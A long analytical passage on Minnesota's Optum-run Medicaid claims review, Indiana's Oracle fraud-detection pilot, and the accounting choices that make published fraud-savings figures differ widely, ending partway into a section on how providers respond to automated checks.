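Governor Tim Walz ordered an outside review of Medicaid billing in October 2025, during two major fraud investigations, according to FOX 9's *MN fraud review*. The state was already closing Housing Stabilization Services, a programme that helped people with disabilities find and keep homes, because of extensive fraud. Alpha News, a conservative news site, reported that spending on the state's autism programme had risen from $83 million in 2021 to $342 million in 2024. In December, federal prosecutors detailed charges involving about $20 million in autism services and $5.65 million in housing services, according to Minnesota DHS's *Corrective Action Plan (CAP) Timeline* (2026).

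The Minnesota Department of Human Services (DHS), which runs the state's Medicaid programme, designated 14 services as high-risk. They are autism therapy, non-emergency medical transport, personal care, housing stabilization, peer support for people recovering from addiction, adult day services, companion care, night supervision, two kinds of support for people with disabilities, recuperative care and three mental health services.

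Optum, a division of UnitedHealth Group, agreed to review past claims for these services and then help check new ones before payment. Minnesota DHS's *MNSITE Work Order Contract* (2025) capped the price at $2,315,160 for the year starting October 24, 2025. At the agreed $177 an hour, that pays for 13,080 hours of work, or about six people working full-time for the year.

The past claims covered January 2022 to October 2025 and totaled $9.4 billion, Minnesota Reformer (2026) reported. All were fee-for-service claims that the state had already paid, so they had passed its existing checks, which by then included more than 700 automated ones, according to Minnesota DHS's *Prepayment Review November 2025 roundtable* (2025). The review excluded claims to managed care insurers.

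### How Optum built the checks

Most of the project's checks are ordinary rules, although the contract describes it as "AI-enabled". According to Optum's *Phase 1 Summary Report* (2026), analysts started from the state's provider manual, which sets out what Medicaid covers and how to bill for it. They used an "AI Policy to SQL Engine", software that helps turn written policy into SQL database queries. The analysts took questions about the manual to state officials, ran the queries on paid claims, showed officials the early results and corrected the logic where needed.

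Optum's *Vulnerability Assessment* (2026) counts 116 checks based on stated policy and 67 that look for excessive billing patterns. The other report gives a total of 192 instead of 183. Policy checks look for duplicate bills, missing authorisations or services beyond a set limit. Pattern checks cover billing that policy does not clearly prohibit, such as a provider that bills the same procedure for a great many patients. Three of the labels that Optum attached to suspicious claims show how simple the tests could be:

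- "Impossible Days": timed services that add up to more than 24 hours in one day
- "Questionable Travel": more than two and a half hours of billed travel
- "Missing Authorization": a claim without the approval that the service requires

Neither report describes a model trained on known fraud or one that gives each claim a probability of fraud. AI helped write the rules faster, and people checked them. Minnesota's results are therefore weak evidence about machine learning, whichever way they turn out.

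For new claims, the contract specified a "hybrid" system. Optum would run its queries on the state's computers every two weeks, instead of daily on its own platform. Its staff would check the results by hand before sending them to DHS, which would investigate the flagged claims and decide what to pay.

The schedule left little time to test the rules. Optum received the claims data on November 10 and was still discussing policy questions about personal care with officials on January 15, a week before the first phase ended. In late February, DHS was still validating the findings, according to John Connolly, then its deputy commissioner (*House Human Services Committee Hearing*, 2026).

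### Five figures for one project

Optum's January reports contain five headline figures, and the largest is about 600 times the smallest.

| Figure | What Optum counted | Claims involved |
|---|---|---|
| $1.75 billion in "potential" recoveries | Payments that clearer policies might have stopped | Paid, 46 months |
| $165 million in "cost avoidance" | The fall in payments from one quarter to the next | Paid, second half of 2025 |
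| $52.3 million in "direct recoveries" | Payments that appear to break a clearly stated policy | Paid, 46 months |
| $21.4 million in provider findings | Suspect payments to 19 providers | Paid; sent to DHS by January 13, 2026 |
| $2.9 million in pre-payment findings | Suspect claims still in the payment system | December 2025 and January 2026 |

Adding the figures together would probably count some of the money twice, because the provider findings came from the same paid claims as the first and third figures. Optum also warned that its observations "are not determinations of fraud, waste, or abuse".

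### The largest figure and the autism programme

Optum attributed $1.05 billion of the $1.75 billion, or 60%, to autism services. But the whole autism programme paid out only about $743 million over the period, according to Alpha News. If that total is right, Optum must have counted some payments more than once. For example, a claim that fails three checks could have its value counted three times. Optum noted under its table that counts "may be duplicated", but it used the full amount in its summary.

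An addendum later cut the figure for potentially improper payments to about $1.0 billion, according to OPEN MINDS's *Minnesota Medicaid Audit Flags $1 Billion In Potentially Improper Payments*, and FOX 9's *DHS Audit* carries a matching correction. The $52.3 million figure did not change. The autism share fell to $703 million, according to Washington Examiner's *‘Third-party’ auditor investigating Minnesota fraud received millions in state Medicaid funds*. That would still be about 95% of the autism programme's payments, which is consistent with Connolly's statement that over 90% of autism claims did not clearly match policies or procedures.

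Flagging nearly every claim barely helps investigators find the improper ones. If the checks flag 90% of claims and catch every improper one, a flagged claim is only 1.11 times as likely to be improper as a claim picked at random (1 ÷ 0.9).

The high rate may reflect the state's policies more than its providers' conduct. Suppose a manual covers therapy sessions but sets no daily limit, and an analyst decides that more than six hours is unreasonable. The query will flag every child who receives seven hours, although no rule forbids it. Optum said the payment system would probably catch all the cases in this category "if policies were refined or updated". Much of the $1.0 billion therefore went to billing that the state's rules allowed or didn't address when it paid.

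Connolly offered two other explanations at a press briefing: the checks may flag claims that deserve payment, and providers may not have had the training to file claims correctly. "We won't know until we do the work to understand," he said. In a news release the same day, Minnesota DHS said the figure was not a measure of fraud and that the state and Optum needed to revise some of the data sets behind the checks.

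Despite these findings, the autism programme is still under suspicion. By July 2026, DHS had made 444 visits to autism providers since October 2024, opened 73 investigations and referred 25 cases to law enforcement. In late October, federal and state authorities raided providers suspected of fraud. DHS has also hired auditors to compare treatment records with bills at the providers whose billing differs most from the norm. This is a much narrower target than 90% of claims, and probably a better one.

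Clearer policies could also save money, even if no provider did anything wrong. A daily limit would stop future Medicaid payments for an eighth hour of therapy. But the savings would depend on how many of those hours children needed, which can't be determined from claims data.

### The clear violations

The $52.3 million is the most useful of Optum's figures because each payment appears to conflict with a written rule. It is about 0.6% of the money reviewed. Transport accounts for $24.0 million, night supervision for $11.5 million and autism services for $8.6 million. The autism figure is a little over 1% of that programme's spending, while the "potential" category covers about 95%.

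Optum called this category "direct recoveries", though the state had not recovered the money. It added that DHS should not expect to recover all of it and that policy interpretation still needed checking. For example, a transport claim with no authorisation in the payment system may have one elsewhere. Optum found that some information affecting payment for transport and three other services is kept outside the claims system.

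The amount actually collected would be lower still. In the 2014 audit of Medicare's Fraud Prevention System, the estimated recovery on overpayments sent for collection was 15%. At that rate, Minnesota would collect about $7.9 million, more than three times the price of the contract, though this comparison leaves out the cost of state staff time. It is unclear whether the Medicare rate applies to Minnesota's transport companies, but the transport total averages about $88,000 per provider, so it would be worth pursuing.

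Optum says personal care made up about 90% of the payments reviewed, presumably by number rather than value, yet only six lines on personal care claims, worth $705.80 in total, broke a clearly stated rule. The state's earlier edits may have stopped most of the obvious errors. Clean billing is an unlikely explanation, because personal care attendants are by far the largest group convicted by Medicaid Fraud Control Units nationally. Rule-based queries can't catch an invented visit if the claim has the right code, a plausible length and a valid authorisation.

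### The $165 million fall in payments

Optum's cost avoidance figure is the drop in payments for the 14 services between the third and fourth quarters of 2025. Optum attributed the drop to a decline in "inappropriate billing" during the payment pause and a period of national attention. It did not compare the 14 services with others or estimate what the state would have paid without the review.

Optum's own checks can have contributed very little that quarter. The company sent DHS its first list of suspect providers, which had four names, on November 25, and its first results on unpaid claims on December 31, the last day of the quarter.

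Several other things changed that autumn, according to the timeline in Minnesota DHS's *program integrity*. The state ended Housing Stabilization Services after October 31, so spending on one of the 14 services was bound to fall. Officials also began to stop payments faster when they detected fraud. In 2025, DHS imposed 490 payment withholds, more than triple the number in 2024. Optum had named only 13 providers by the end of December, so Optum's lists could explain fewer than 3% of the withholds even if DHS withheld payment from all 13.

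A change in the payment schedule may account for much of the rest. DHS used to pay claims at the end of the two-week cycle in which they arrived. To allow time for review, it began paying them one cycle later, which delayed every provider's payments once, in December and January. Payments for the 14 services averaged about $47 million a week over the 46 months. If one cycle's payments moved from December into January, the quarter's total would fall by about $94 million, more than half of the claimed saving, but the state would not have saved any money.

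This calculation is rough, since weekly payments in late 2025 may have differed from the average. Some dishonest providers may also have stopped billing once they knew someone was checking. That would save money, but the governor's announcement could have had that effect without any software.

### The leads that reached the state

Optum's provider findings are closer to what an investigator needs. Its staff looked for patterns in the query results and sent DHS lists of providers to review for possible suspension. Four lists sent between November 25 and January 13 covered 19 providers and $21.4 million in paid claims. Two transport providers accounted for more than $13 million of that, while several others had findings of less than $10,000. Optum ranked each provider as high, medium or low priority, based on how blatant the pattern was and how much money was involved.

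Investigators can feasibly review a list this short, but not the millions of claim lines in the "potential" category. DHS has not published what its investigators concluded about the 19.

The $2.9 million in pre-payment findings combines $231,426 from December and $2.67 million from January. It includes many claims that the state's system had already stopped. Optum recorded what was about to happen to each flagged claim:

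| Status in the state's system | December | January | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| About to be paid | $155,928 | $206,578 | $362,505 |
| Already suspended | $75,499 | $2,465,439 | $2,540,938 |
| Total | $231,426 | $2,672,017 | $2,903,443 |

Only about $363,000, or 12% of the total, was in claims that the state was about to pay. In December, a quarter of the claim lines that Optum's checks flagged (1,642) were ones the system was already going to deny. These lines add nothing to the dollar total because the state would not have paid them.

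The suspended claims are harder to interpret. In January about 83% of the suspended money was in autism claims ($2.04 million), and every suspended claim carried the same code. DHS was holding payments across all 14 services around that time, so the suspensions may reflect that general delay rather than suspicion of specific claims. If so, some of the claims would have been paid if Optum hadn't flagged them, and the $363,000 understates what the new checks added. But a flag permanently stops a payment only if a reviewer agrees with it.

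### What prepayment review has produced since

Connolly told legislators that Optum spends about five days on each batch of claims, and DHS then spends about five more on the ones Optum flags. DHS can release a claim, ask the provider for case notes, or refer it to its inspector general.

The first batch contained more than 80,000 claims, according to Becker's *Optum begins Minnesota Medicaid audit*. Minnesota Reformer reported that DHS denied just over 70 claims in the first two-week cycle, none for suspected fraud. That is fewer than one in 1,000. The contract costs about $89,000 per two-week cycle, so the denied claims would have to average nearly $1,300 each to cover it. Shireen Gandhi, then DHS's temporary commissioner, expected the system to catch more fraud as it matured. Results from one early cycle are a poor basis for judging the full year.

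Better figures have not followed. DHS's programme integrity page, with data up to late October 2026, gives no separate count of the claims that prepayment review has held, denied or released. DHS does publish totals for its enforcement as a whole:

- By October 2026 it had referred 379 providers of high-risk services for possible prosecution that year.
- On October 29 it had 1,761 open cases.
- Since 2020 it has identified more than $56 million for recovery.

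These totals combine leads from every source, including tips, site visits and DHS's own analysts. The last total, the amount DHS has identified since 2020, rose from more than $50 million in February to more than $56 million by July. It should have roughly doubled if the state had turned most of Optum's $52.3 million in clear violations into formal demands. DHS may count these demands elsewhere or may still be working through them, but the published figures show no sign that it has pursued most of the money.

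The strongest case for analytics in Minnesota predates Optum's review. DHS says new data tools first flagged discrepancies among Housing Stabilization Services providers, which led to a wave of investigations and payment withholds. DHS does not say how many of the flagged providers turned out to be honest.

The effect of prepayment review will also be hard to isolate in 2026. In the first five months of the year, DHS re-examined the enrolment of nearly 5,600 high-risk providers, with unannounced site visits, and sent disenrolment notices to 3,411 of them, mostly over incomplete paperwork. It referred 59 of those to its inspector general. More than half of the 3,411 later met the requirements. Any fall in billing over the year could come from these checks, the enrolment freeze or criminal prosecutions rather than prepayment review. Payment delays from prepayment review also interrupted some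 providers' payrolls, which could have reduced the care they gave and billed for.

Outsiders can do little to check the tool. DHS redacted the lists of vulnerabilities and recommendations from Optum's reports, partly to keep fraudsters from using them as a guide. It is reasonable to keep the exact thresholds secret, but the state could publish how many flags its reviewers upheld without helping anyone evade detection. The state's legislative auditor has access to the unredacted report, according to the Washington Examiner. As of early December 2026, the auditor does not appear to have published an evaluation of the prepayment review.

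An independent evaluation would be especially useful because Optum has a commercial interest in the result. The contract says the work will lay the foundation for a future claims-editing and prepayment system. For its *Minnesota DHS/MNIT Claims Editing System Assessment* (2026), Optum ran six months of the state's claims through its own editing product to estimate what the state could save with it. The estimate is redacted. The assessment says Optum's final results typically differ from preliminary ones by no more than 3–5%, but the "potential" figure in Optum's other assessment, which was marked final, fell by more than 40%.

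CMS has also used its own analytics in Minnesota. According to DHS, federal officials have cited machine learning and AI as evidence that 870 Minnesota providers are at high risk of fraud or aberrant billing, but have refused to share the criteria or the underlying information. If DHS is right, the state can't investigate these flags or measure how many are correct. The dispute is part of a larger one over federal money, in which CMS paused $549.7 million in Medicaid funding between February and July, according to KFF's *Pauses in Federal Medicaid Funding for Minnesota* (2026).

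### Indiana's 90-day pilot

Indiana announced its pilot in June 2026. CMS arranged for the state to use Oracle's software free for 90 days (96.3XKE, *Indiana FSSA to use artificial intelligence to find Medicaid fraud*, 2026). The state was already worried about home care. By July, officials said they had found $200 million in errors among home care providers, and they stopped certifying new ones (Thorp, *Amid claims of fraud and abuse, Indiana pauses certification*, 2026).

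As announced, Indiana's plan was more ambitious than Minnesota's. According to the announcement, reproduced by Federighi (2026) in *State of Indiana Partners with CMS and Oracle*, AI and machine learning would analyse claims in close to real time and identify suspect billing before payment. The software would also assemble case files with evidence and timelines for investigators, and recommend new edits. CMS, the state, fraud units and law enforcement would share one platform. At the end, the partners would report on whether the approach could work in other states.

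In the first results, released in December, the software flagged $69 million in suspicious activity that nobody had flagged before, according to WBIW's *Indiana AI Pilot flags $69 million in potential Medicaid fraud* (2026). It also independently flagged nearly $38 million in potential abuse that was already under investigation. Officials stressed that they had not verified the amounts, and state investigators were only beginning to review them.

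The announcement omits the total value of the claims the software examined and the number of providers it flagged, so we can't tell whether the $69 million represents a few extreme cases or small amounts from thousands of providers. It also gives no figure for claims stopped before payment, although stopping them was the pilot's first objective. The state paid nothing for the software, so the pilot can't show whether the software would be worth its normal price.

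### What the overlap with existing cases is worth

Of Indiana's two figures, the $38 million is more informative because it means that about 35% of the money the software flagged was already under investigation. Investigators probably look into only a small part of Medicaid spending, so if the software had flagged bills at random, far less of the flagged money would have been under investigation. The software therefore seems to flag the kind of billing that investigators find suspicious.

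The agreement between the software's results and Indiana's open investigations doesn't show that the software finds fraud, because an open investigation is only a suspicion and many end without a finding. The agreement means little if those investigations began with similar searches for unusual billing. It would be stronger evidence if most of them had begun with whistleblowers or patients. Its value also depends on what Oracle's team knew about the open cases. The pilot was meant to put investigators and the software on a shared platform, so the final report should explain how information about those cases was kept out of the models.

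The state has not given the total amount under investigation, so the overlap also can't be used to calculate recall, the share of that total the software found. The software would have found nearly all of a $40 million total but less than 10% of a $400 million one.

The overlap is even weaker evidence about the new $69 million. Investigators have probably already taken up many of the most obvious cases, so the software's new flags would include a higher share of honest but unusual providers. That share could also be lower, if the software detects schemes that people tend to miss. Even if all of the $38 million proves to be improper, anywhere from none to all of the $69 million could be improper.

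Indiana could test the software on past cases without waiting for those investigations to finish. It could run the software on providers whose cases have closed, including those it cleared, using claims from before each investigation began. This would show whether the software flags guilty providers more often than innocent ones, and how many months before the investigation it would have flagged them.

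## Why do published savings figures differ so widely?

Two people can correctly calculate the savings from the same case and get answers that differ by a factor of 30. For example, a hypothetical home care agency bills a state's Medicaid programme $100,000 a month. Software flags a year of its claims, worth $1.2 million. Reviewers read the records and confirm $300,000 in improper payments, of which the state collects $80,000. The work costs $60,000. The state also suspends payments to the agency and projects that this will prevent another $1.2 million in payments over the next year.

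| Who might publish it | Headline | What it includes | Return per dollar spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software vendor | "$2.4 million in exposure" | Flagged claims and projected payments | $40.00 |
| Governor | "$1.5 million saved" | Confirmed overpayments and projected payments | $25.00 |
| Medicaid agency | "$300,000 in overpayments found" | Confirmed overpayments | $5.00 |
| Auditor | "$80,000 recovered" | Money collected | $1.33 |

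A budget office might subtract the cost and report a gain of $20,000, or 33 cents per dollar.

Real figures from a single agency can differ even more. CMS's *Medicare and Medicaid Integrity Programs for Fiscal Year (FY) 2024* (2025) reports Medicare savings for fiscal 2024 ranging from $207 million for the edits in the agency's Fraud Prevention System (FPS) to $26.3 billion for all the agency's work against improper payments.

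### From flag to cash

Counting the money earlier in a case produces a higher figure. This difference in timing accounts for most of the gap between FPS's identified and adjusted savings, and for much of the 600-fold spread in Optum's figures for Minnesota.

Vendors tend to count savings before the money is recovered. Codoxo's *State Medicaid Agency achieves 1,500% ROI in 12 weeks*, a marketing case study, describes an unnamed state agency that used the company's AI software. It lists over $4 million in "back-billing opportunity", nearly $7 million in "total risk exposure" and an "estimated hard recovery" of over $4.7 million. Codoxo gives neither the cost nor the method. If the 1,500% refers to the $4.7 million, the cost was about $300,000.

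The word "estimated" suggests that the agency had not yet collected the money, and 12 weeks leaves little time for repayment demands and appeals. If it eventually collected 15%, the rate CMS expected in 2014 for Medicare overpayments sent for collection, it would receive about $700,000, or a little over $2 per dollar spent. That could still be worth the price, but nobody can check because the agency isn't named.

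Official federal return figures also include money not yet collected. HHS OIG's *Saving Taxpayer Dollars in Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) reports a return of $12.70 for every dollar spent on the inspector general's office, which covers Medicare, Medicaid and the health department's other programmes. Hall Render's *OIG Recounts Historic Recovery Numbers in Its Latest Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026) explains that this return consists of expected recoveries and receivables, meaning money that others have agreed to repay. Agreed repayments are much more certain than amounts that have only been flagged, but some go unpaid. One of the audits listed in HHS OIG's *Potential Cost Savings* found more than $1 billion in Medicaid overpayments that earlier audits had identified but CMS had not recovered.

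HHS OIG also gives a "total monetary impact" of $19.04 billion for the year, which appears to be a much looser measure. For the first half of that year, it reported $16.6 billion in real and potential savings. Axios' *HHS watchdog finds more than $16B in health savings* (2025) attributes $3.5 billion of this to investigations and $451 million to audits. The other $12 billion or so depended on HHS adopting OIG's recommendations.

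News coverage can easily blur the distinction. Becker's reported HHS OIG's total for October 2025 to March 2026 under the headline *Federal healthcare watchdog reports $5.6B in recoveries, savings*, while the headline of Miller (2026), *Healthcare fraud recoveries top $5.5 billion despite enforcement slowdown*, mentions only recoveries.

### How far ahead to project

The hypothetical state projected one year of avoided payments. Its headline savings figure would have changed in direct proportion to the length of that period, and real agencies use periods from six months to ten years or more.

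CMS projects six months of savings when it suspends a Medicare provider's payments and one year of savings when it deactivates a provider, a step the provider can usually reverse by reapplying. When it revokes a provider's right to bill, it projects savings for the whole period the provider is barred from returning, normally one to ten years, and counts all of those savings in the year of the revocation.

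Utah has used different time periods for the same kind of savings estimate. The Utah Office of Inspector General, which looks for fraud and waste in Medicaid, told the public that it projected savings no more than three years ahead. Its later annual reports gave five years as the rule, according to the Utah Office of the Legislative Auditor General's *A Performance Audit of the Office of Inspector General of Medicaid Services* (2025). The auditors found one case with nine years of projected savings.

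Applied to the invented agency's $100,000 a month, before any adjustment, these rules give:

| Period | Where it applies | Projected savings | Return per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | Medicare suspensions | $600,000 | $10 |
| 1 year | Medicare deactivations | $1.2 million | $20 |
| 3 years | Utah's original guidance | $3.6 million | $60 |
| 5 years | Utah's later reports | $6 million | $100 |
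| 9 years | Utah's longest projection | $10.8 million | $180 |
| 10 years | Long Medicare revocations | $12 million | $200 |

Utah's auditors found nine cases since 2018 that went beyond five years. Together they were worth more than $23 million, more than the office's entire reported cost avoidance in four of the previous five years.

Medicare savings figures also depend on long projections. CMS attributes $9.3 billion of its fiscal 2024 savings to action against suppliers suspected of the urinary catheter fraud, and 98% of that came from revocations. The 15 best-known suppliers billed about $4 billion. CMS's estimate may cover more suppliers than those 15, but CMS still seems to have assumed that the scheme would have continued for years, even though several private insurers had already noticed it.

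### What would have happened anyway

A projection also depends on an assumption about what the provider would otherwise have billed. CMS assumes the provider would have continued its past pattern. But software often flags providers because their billing is unusually high, and such billing tends to fall on its own. If the hypothetical agency's billing had been about to return to $60,000 a month, an accurate projection for the year would be $720,000 instead of $1.2 million.

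Some of the avoided payments would have paid for legitimate care. Reviewers confirmed only a quarter of the agency's billing as improper, and patients who need the other three quarters will look for care elsewhere. Medicaid will then pay another agency for it. CMS allows for this in Medicare by multiplying its projection by the share of spending that disappeared after similar revocations in the past:

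share saved = (A − B) ÷ C

Here A is what all providers received for the same patients and types of service in the 180 days before the revocation, B is what they received in the 180 days after it, and C is what the revoked provider alone received before it. Suppose the invented agency received $600,000 in 180 days and other providers received $200,000 for the same patients. Afterwards, payments to all providers come to $650,000:

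(800,000 − 650,000) ÷ 600,000 = 25%

The $1.2 million projection becomes $300,000.

This correction is sensible, but it counts care that patients lose as money saved. If other agencies could take on only $300,000 of the $450,000 in legitimate care, payments afterwards would be $500,000 and the share saved would rise to 50%. Half of the resulting $600,000 in savings would come from patients going without care they needed. CMS also calculates one factor for each type of provider, so it applies the same factor to a clinic that loses its billing rights over paperwork as to one that billed for patients who didn't exist.

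The next adjustment is for savings that would have occurred without the software. Suppose a former employee would have reported the agency three months later, and the state would have suspended it then. The software prevented only three months of improper payments, or $75,000 at $25,000 a month. It also deserves little credit for the $80,000 collected, because the tip would have led to that too. CMS makes no such adjustment when it links cases to FPS.

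Utah's office avoids some of these guesses by comparing billing before and after it acts. In its published example, providers were leaving lights for treating newborn jaundice in homes longer than necessary. Medicaid paid $652,288 for the lights in the three years before the office's review and $240,704 in the three years after. The office claimed the whole $411,584 difference as the result of its work.

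This method uses real bills, but it treats every change over the period as an effect of the review. The number of claims fell by 88% while payments fell by 63%, so the average claim tripled from about $53 to $163. The office doesn't explain the increase, but providers may have started to put several days on one claim, or prices may have changed. Comparing the lights with other home equipment over the same years would have helped to separate the review's effect from other changes.

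### What else goes into the total

Double counting can inflate a total even if every entry is correct. Suppose a state withholds $80,000 from a provider during a payment suspension, then applies the money to what the provider owes. The state could report the same $80,000 as both prevented and recovered. To avoid this in Medicare, CMS subtracts claims it approves during a suspension from the savings it attributes to that suspension.

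Money on hold is different from money saved. CMS's annual report for 2025, *Crushing Fraud*, puts the amount on hold at the end of the year at $5.7 billion, some of which may go back to providers when their suspensions end.

Different agencies can also report the same money. The $650 million McKinsey settlement appears in both HHS OIG's report for early fiscal 2025 and that year's recoveries by the Medicaid Fraud Control Units (MFCUs), so adding the two totals would probably count it twice.

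Other totals include savings that have little to do with improper billing. Alabama Medicaid's *Measureable Cost Avoidance* reports $305 million for fiscal 2018, of which $301 million came from bills that Medicare or another insurer should have paid first. The state's work on misconduct by providers and patients accounted for $4.1 million, or 1.3%. Making other insurers pay first also produced $9.8 billion of CMS's $26.3 billion in Medicare savings, while edits in the Fraud Prevention System (FPS) produced less than 1% of that total.

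### Costs, and whose money it is

Returns depend as much on which costs are included as on the savings. If the invented agency's $60,000 covers only reviewers and the software costs another $40,000, the cash return per dollar spent falls from $1.33 to 80 cents. A 1,500% return on investment can also be misread. Strictly, it means $16 back for each dollar spent, because the first dollar only repays the cost, but many agencies would use it to mean $15.

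Savings figures can vary from year to year when a few large cases account for most of the money recovered. MFCUs returned $3.46 per dollar spent in fiscal 2024, according to Epstein Becker Green (2025), and $4.64 in fiscal 2025. Without the McKinsey settlement, the return would have fallen to about $3.10 in 2025. LeadingAge, an association of non-profit care providers, points out that some of the 2025 collections came from investigations that began in earlier years, while the costs are only for 2025.

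In Medicaid, the state and the federal government also share any money recovered. If the federal government pays 60% of the invented state's Medicaid bills, it is owed $48,000 of the $80,000 collected, and the state keeps $32,000. The state gains $2,000 if it paid half of the $60,000 cost and loses $28,000 if it paid all of it.

CMS reports only the federal share of savings in Medicaid and the Children's Health Insurance Program, which came to $1.5 billion in fiscal 2024. About 60% of this was federal matching money that CMS stopped states from receiving or took back from them. This saves federal money but can shift the cost to the states. Recoveries from the work of CMS's own fraud contractors, the UPICs, came to $19.3 million.

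Together, these choices make a large difference in Utah's figures. For 2019, the inspector general's office claimed a return of $7.60 per dollar spent, based on $4.7 million in collections and about $18 million in cost avoidance. Without the cost avoidance, the return was about $1.56. The legislature's auditors divided cash deposits by the office's spending and got $1.15. Over nine years their figure averaged $1.10, and in five of those years the state got back less than it spent.

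### Extrapolation and Minnesota's $112 million

Reviewers seldom read every claim, so even a "confirmed" amount may be an estimate. Suppose an agency submitted 12,000 claims of $100 each. Reviewers pick 100 at random and find 25 improper, worth $2,500. Each sampled claim represents 120 claims, so they multiply by 120 and report $300,000. With a sample this small, the 95% confidence interval runs from about $200,000 to $400,000. A common safeguard is to demand repayment of only an amount near the lower end of that range.

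A dispute between CMS and Minnesota shows how much extrapolation can multiply a figure. In November 2026, CMS permanently refused the state more than $112 million in federal matching money for July to September 2025. The refusal followed an audit of records and did not result from an AI tool. According to MPR News' *Minnesota Medicaid reimbursements totaling more than $112M denied by Trump administration* (2026), CMS examined 330 claims from a quarter with more than 6 million claims for high-risk services. John Connolly, who now heads the state's human services department, said in a statement that CMS rejected 78 of the 330, worth about $112,000, and extrapolated to an amount roughly 1,000 times as large (Ape, 2026, *Federal government denies $112M in Minnesota Medicaid reimbursements*).

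CMS's letter cited missing documents and records with mismatched dates, according to The Hill's *CMS blocks $112M in Medicaid funding to Minnesota* (2026). Minnesota says the faults were administrative, such as incomplete signatures, dates and addresses, and that it has already paid the providers. Connolly has questioned how CMS chose the 330 claims, how it calculated the total and whether officials confused paperwork mistakes with fraud. The state has 60 days to appeal.

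A factor of 1,000 doesn't show that CMS made a mistake, since the national PERM audit multiplies the errors in its fee-for-service sample by nearly 3,500. Whether the factor is right depends on how CMS drew the sample and weighted the claims, and the published numbers are only indirect evidence of that. If CMS had picked 330 claims purely at random, each would represent about 18,000, and $112,000 would become $2 billion. That is more than three times what the state typically pays for these services in a quarter, so CMS must have used another method.

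The rejected claims also averaged about $1,400, while the average high-risk claim was probably closer to $100. CMS may have deliberately sampled more of the large claims, which is legitimate if the calculation weights each claim correctly. Outsiders can't check the weighting without the formula.

Even if CMS's calculation is right, the $112 million is an estimate of payments without adequate records, not of fraud. If the state bears the cost, the public as a whole saves nothing, though the state could ask providers to return the money. KFF reports that Minnesota has contested nearly all the federal Medicaid money that CMS paused in 2026, $519.2 million in total.

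### Incentives, and the case for counting prevention

Almost everyone who publishes a savings figure benefits from a large one. Codoxo's case study ends with the agency extending its use of the software to more kinds of claims. Inspectors general and fraud units can use high returns to justify their budgets, and politicians can claim credit for them. CMS (2026) announced Medicare savings of $41.9 billion and a return of $22.30 per dollar for fiscal 2025, the highest ever. It attributed them to "bold actions this administration has taken to crush fraud", although the fiscal year began almost four months before the administration took office. Cost avoidance made up 68% of the total, and recoveries alone would give a return of about $3.40 per dollar.

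Officials can also have an incentive to report small figures. A state accused of tolerating fraud has reason to describe errors as paperwork mistakes, while the federal officials accusing it have reason to describe the same errors as fraud.

CMS still has a good argument for counting prevention, because money is hard to recover once a provider has it. If the invented state had stopped all of the agency's improper claims before paying them, it would have kept $300,000 but had a cash return of zero. Instead it paid first, recovered only $80,000, and reported a return of $1.33, so an office judged only on recoveries would look better if it let the fraud happen.

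Cash returns understate the savings from tools that work before payment, and unadjusted projections usually overstate them. Utah's auditors recommended that the state reconsider whether cost avoidance is a useful measure, and noted that the inspectors general in Texas and New York have no plans to adopt it as a key measure. Dropping it seems a mistake if the tool's main purpose is prevention. A better option is the auditors' other suggestion that the office, if it keeps the measure, publish the method, justify the projection period and show the calculation every year.

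### What a savings report should disclose

To make one savings figure comparable with another, a report would need to give:

- **Stages:** the amounts flagged, confirmed, demanded, upheld on appeal and collected, each listed separately.
- **Projection:** how many months of future payments the estimate covers, why, and in which year the savings count.
- **Baseline:** what the provider would have billed without the action, preferably judged against similar providers.
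- **Legitimate care:** how much moved to other providers and how much patients lost.
- **Credit:** how many cases also had a tip or another source, and how much sooner the software found them.
- **Overlap:** which amounts also appear under another heading or in another agency's total.
- **Costs:** spending on software, reviewers, investigations and appeals, and whether the savings are before or after these costs.
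- **Shares:** how much goes to the state, the federal government and any managed care insurer.
- **Sampling:** how reviewers chose the claims, how many they read, the formula for the total and its margin of error.

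## Do automated checks change how providers bill?

A state can catch more improper claims each year and still pay just as many if providers also submit more of them. Whether automated checks reduce improper billing therefore depends on how providers respond. The best evidence on their response comes from audits, payment rules and lawsuits in Medicare, not from AI.

### How detection could lower improper billing

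Automated checks change billing most directly when they lead a state to remove a provider. If the state stops paying a home care agency that bills for visits that never happened, those bills end, unless the owner returns through another company. Checks can also deter providers that nobody has caught. Honest providers may respond by keeping better records, which lowers the official improper payment rate but saves little if the care was real.

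Deterrence depends on what a provider expects to gain from a bad claim:

expected gain = payment − cost of care − (chance of being caught × amount then owed)

Repayment demands deter providers that spend money on care much better than providers that invent their services. An agency that bills $100 for an invented visit spends nothing on care. If it only has to repay the $100 when caught, a 30% chance of detection still leaves an expected gain of $70. A hospital that receives $8,000 for an unnecessary stay may have spent $6,000 on it. If it must repay the $8,000 when caught, it loses money on average once the chance of detection passes 25%.

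Larger penalties deter false billing only if the provider can pay them. The False Claims Act, the main civil law against overbilling the federal government, allows damages of up to three times the false amount. If a provider must pay $300 for each false $100 claim that is caught, billing for invented visits loses money on average once the chance of detection passes one in three. But a company that has already emptied its bank account has little to lose from such a penalty.

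Software can raise the chance of being caught. Providers who don't know that it has done so have no reason to change.

### How providers could adapt

Fraudsters can move to services that get less scrutiny. According to GAO, some fraudsters in western states have enrolled as hospices in recent years to bill Medicare. Because each state runs its own Medicaid checks, owners could also move to a state with weaker ones.

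Other providers could make false claims look like normal billing. An agency that knows its peers average 18 hours per patient per week can bill for invented hours while keeping its total at that average. Peer comparison would then miss the scheme, but it would still limit how much the agency could steal per patient.

Fraudsters can also protect themselves by moving quickly, as the urinary catheter scheme in Medicare showed. If they expect to lose one company, they can prepare another. They can also buy patients' identities, as GAO found when it twice bought personal data, including Medicare numbers, from dark web marketplaces.

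GAO has warned about AI-made records. If a reviewer accepts a convincing fake, the state records the flag as a false positive, and a model trained on past reviews would then learn not to flag similar providers. Evidence the provider does not control, such as an interview with the patient, would be a better check.

The number of flags may therefore fall because providers are billing more honestly or because they have learned what the software checks for.

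### Audits of Medicare hospital stays

Medicare's Recovery Audit Contractors are private firms that audit paid claims and earn a share of the improper payments they correct. In 2011, Medicare allowed them to challenge hospital admissions as unnecessary. Each firm used an algorithm to flag claims, and a nurse or medical coder usually read the records before deciding. Most newer tools work in a similar way. In 2011, 57% of these manual reviews found no error, 37% found an overpayment and 6% found an underpayment.

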